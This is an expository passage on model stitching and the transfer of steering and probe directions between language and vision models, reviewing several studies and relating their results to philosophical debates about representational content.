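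When a researcher trains a stitch on labels, the labels determine which states are paired. Smith and colleagues showed this by joining a digit network to itself and training the stitch to send each 0 to the class for 1, each 1 to the class for 2, and so on. At the later layers, the stitched network worked as well as the original. Matching clusters this way is circular, because the researcher supplied the correspondence.

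One remedy is to train the stitch without labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts training on the task with direct matching, where the stitch has to reproduce the receiver's activity for the same input. The shifted digits would fail this test, because the receiver's activity for a 0 lies in its cluster for 0. The colour network might still pass, because if every 0 is on a red background, the clusters for red and for 0 contain the same images, and a map between their centres is easy to find.

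*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts the criticism and argues that the problem arises because ordinary stitching does not account for which changes in the input each network ignores. The colour network, for example, ignores changes of shape. A version of stitching that accounts for these differences could distinguish networks that rely on different cues. Changing stitching in this way is better than abandoning it, but researchers still need inputs that separate the cues.

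The stitch itself may also add computing power. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) controls for this by inserting the same stitch into each original model. Joining two large vision models, SigLIP2 and DINOv2, generally gave better results than either control, so the stitch's added capacity can't explain the improvement. But the improvement is also evidence that the two models hold partly different information, so it doesn't indicate that they are the same.

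### Carrying a direction from one model to another

Stitching replaces everything in a layer, but researchers can also move a single direction, such as the one that makes a model's writing more positive. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The researcher averages the source model's activity over positive examples and over negative examples, then subtracts one average from the other. A linear map, fitted on the two models' hidden states, translates the difference into the receiving model's layer. Adding the result to that model's activity, which is called steering, should change its behaviour in the same way.

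Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained the maps to reproduce activity, not to predict labels, so the objection about label training doesn't apply. When they fed the output of GPT-2 small's early layers into GPT-2 medium's later ones, the loss was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 and worse than the medium model's 2.77. The loss was 3.28 when they went from the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

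They also moved directions that make Gemma 2 answer in another European language. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, a difference that an average over all the languages would hide. The results were better for more common languages.

A direction taken from a small model can have the same effect in much larger ones. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This direction shortens the model's reasoning and reduces its expressions of doubt. It had the same effect in larger Qwen3 models, up to 235 billion parameters, though the researchers tuned its strength for each one.

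Models from different families are a harder test. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted maps between the models on ordinary text, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. For a fair comparison, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

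When moved from one model to another, probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. But nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than ordinary text, which may explain part of the loss.

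Within each model, the best probe direction was not the best direction for steering. For truthfulness, steering with the probe direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference between averages. So when two features are matched because probes can detect both, a separate test is needed to show whether both can be used to steer.

Murphy and Brostow moved directions for thousands of words between models. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. They fitted a single rotation between two models using some of the words and tested it on others. As a control, they shuffled the word pairings before fitting. The table shows their main results. The figures for the image classifiers are in nats, and a rise of 3.1 multiplies the odds of the target by about 22.

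| Direction moved | Measure | Rotated direction | Receiver's own | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models | Correlation of effects on 2,499 other words with those of the receiver's own direction | 0.78 | 1 | 0 or below |
| From language models to Qwen3-VL | New object reported in the altered half of a photograph | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| From language models to image classifiers | Rise in the target class | 3.10 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
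| From image classifiers to language models | Rise in the class name | 3.11 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

The image classifiers were never trained on text, but a direction from a language model still raised the right class, with 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes. The right class came out ahead of all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. Like the whole-layer comparisons of vision and language models, this suggests that the two kinds of model match more closely on broad categories than on fine ones.

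The 0.78 for language models shows that the receiver responds to an imported direction much as it does to its own. It doesn't show that the two matched states do the same work in their own networks, because the same receiver's later layers produced both sets of side effects. A closer test is to steer each model with its own direction for a word and compare the side effects between models. When Murphy and Brostow did this, the correlation was only about 0.45.

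Good alignment between layers doesn't guarantee that a transfer will work. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained maps between three pairs of language models and used them to translate one model's activity for a question into the other's. The translated activity was closest to the receiving model's own activity for the same question 45–50% of the time, against 5% by chance. But when the receiving model wrote text with the translated activity inserted, the text could be traced to the right question in 7 of 30 trials for one pair, against none for a control, and in no trials for the other two pairs. With so few trials, this is weak evidence about any one pair, but all three had matched about equally well before the intervention.

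*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that translated emotion directions could steer a second model even when they only modestly resembled that model's own directions.

### Causal role and content

Two states can match by members or distances but fail an intervention test, or pass the test without matching in those ways, so causal role is a separate ground for pairing them. Intervention tests also address Fodor and Lepore's point about what else the neurons are connected to, because an intervention measures the effect of those connections.

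However, effects on the output cannot show what a state responds to. In the camouflaged-tank story, both networks' clusters lead to the answer "tank", so removing either one would have the same effect. The same problem arises with real networks, the colour and digit networks, which only inputs such as a 0 on the wrong background would distinguish.

Even a complete match of causes and effects would not settle Putnam's "water" example. Cárdenas Piepereit is similarly cautious about the one pair that worked. When the translated question was about the wheels on a bicycle, the receiver wrote about how many legs animals have. Something that affects the output had moved between the models. Cárdenas Piepereit calls it the vehicle and makes no claim about its content.

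Choosing which behaviour to measure also requires interpretation. Sadeghi and Becker measured truthfulness by whether a model shifted towards answers that people had labelled true. A direction that represents "true" and one that represents "what the people who write such tests accept" could score the same on this measure. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that stitching results depend on the task, which they see as the trade-off for ignoring irrelevant features.

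Murphy and Brostow measured the effect on thousands of words, which avoids choosing one behaviour by its meaning, but they still had to decide which outputs correspond. They paired words between language models by spelling, and paired an image classifier's classes with words by the names people had given the classes. Shea relies on the meaning of the outputs in much the same way. Relying on this meaning isn't circular for hidden states if the words used in the test weren't used to fit the map, but the method still assumes some shared meaning at the output.

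The choice of outputs also determines how strict the test is. Suppose one cluster tracks dogs and another tracks dog leads. If the only outputs are "dog" and "no dog", both clusters push towards "dog" and appear to have the same role. Adding an output for "lead" distinguishes them. With thousands of outputs, hardly any two states will have exactly the same effects, so the researcher has to decide which differences matter for content. Holists face the same difficulty in deciding which differences in the beliefs surrounding a concept matter.
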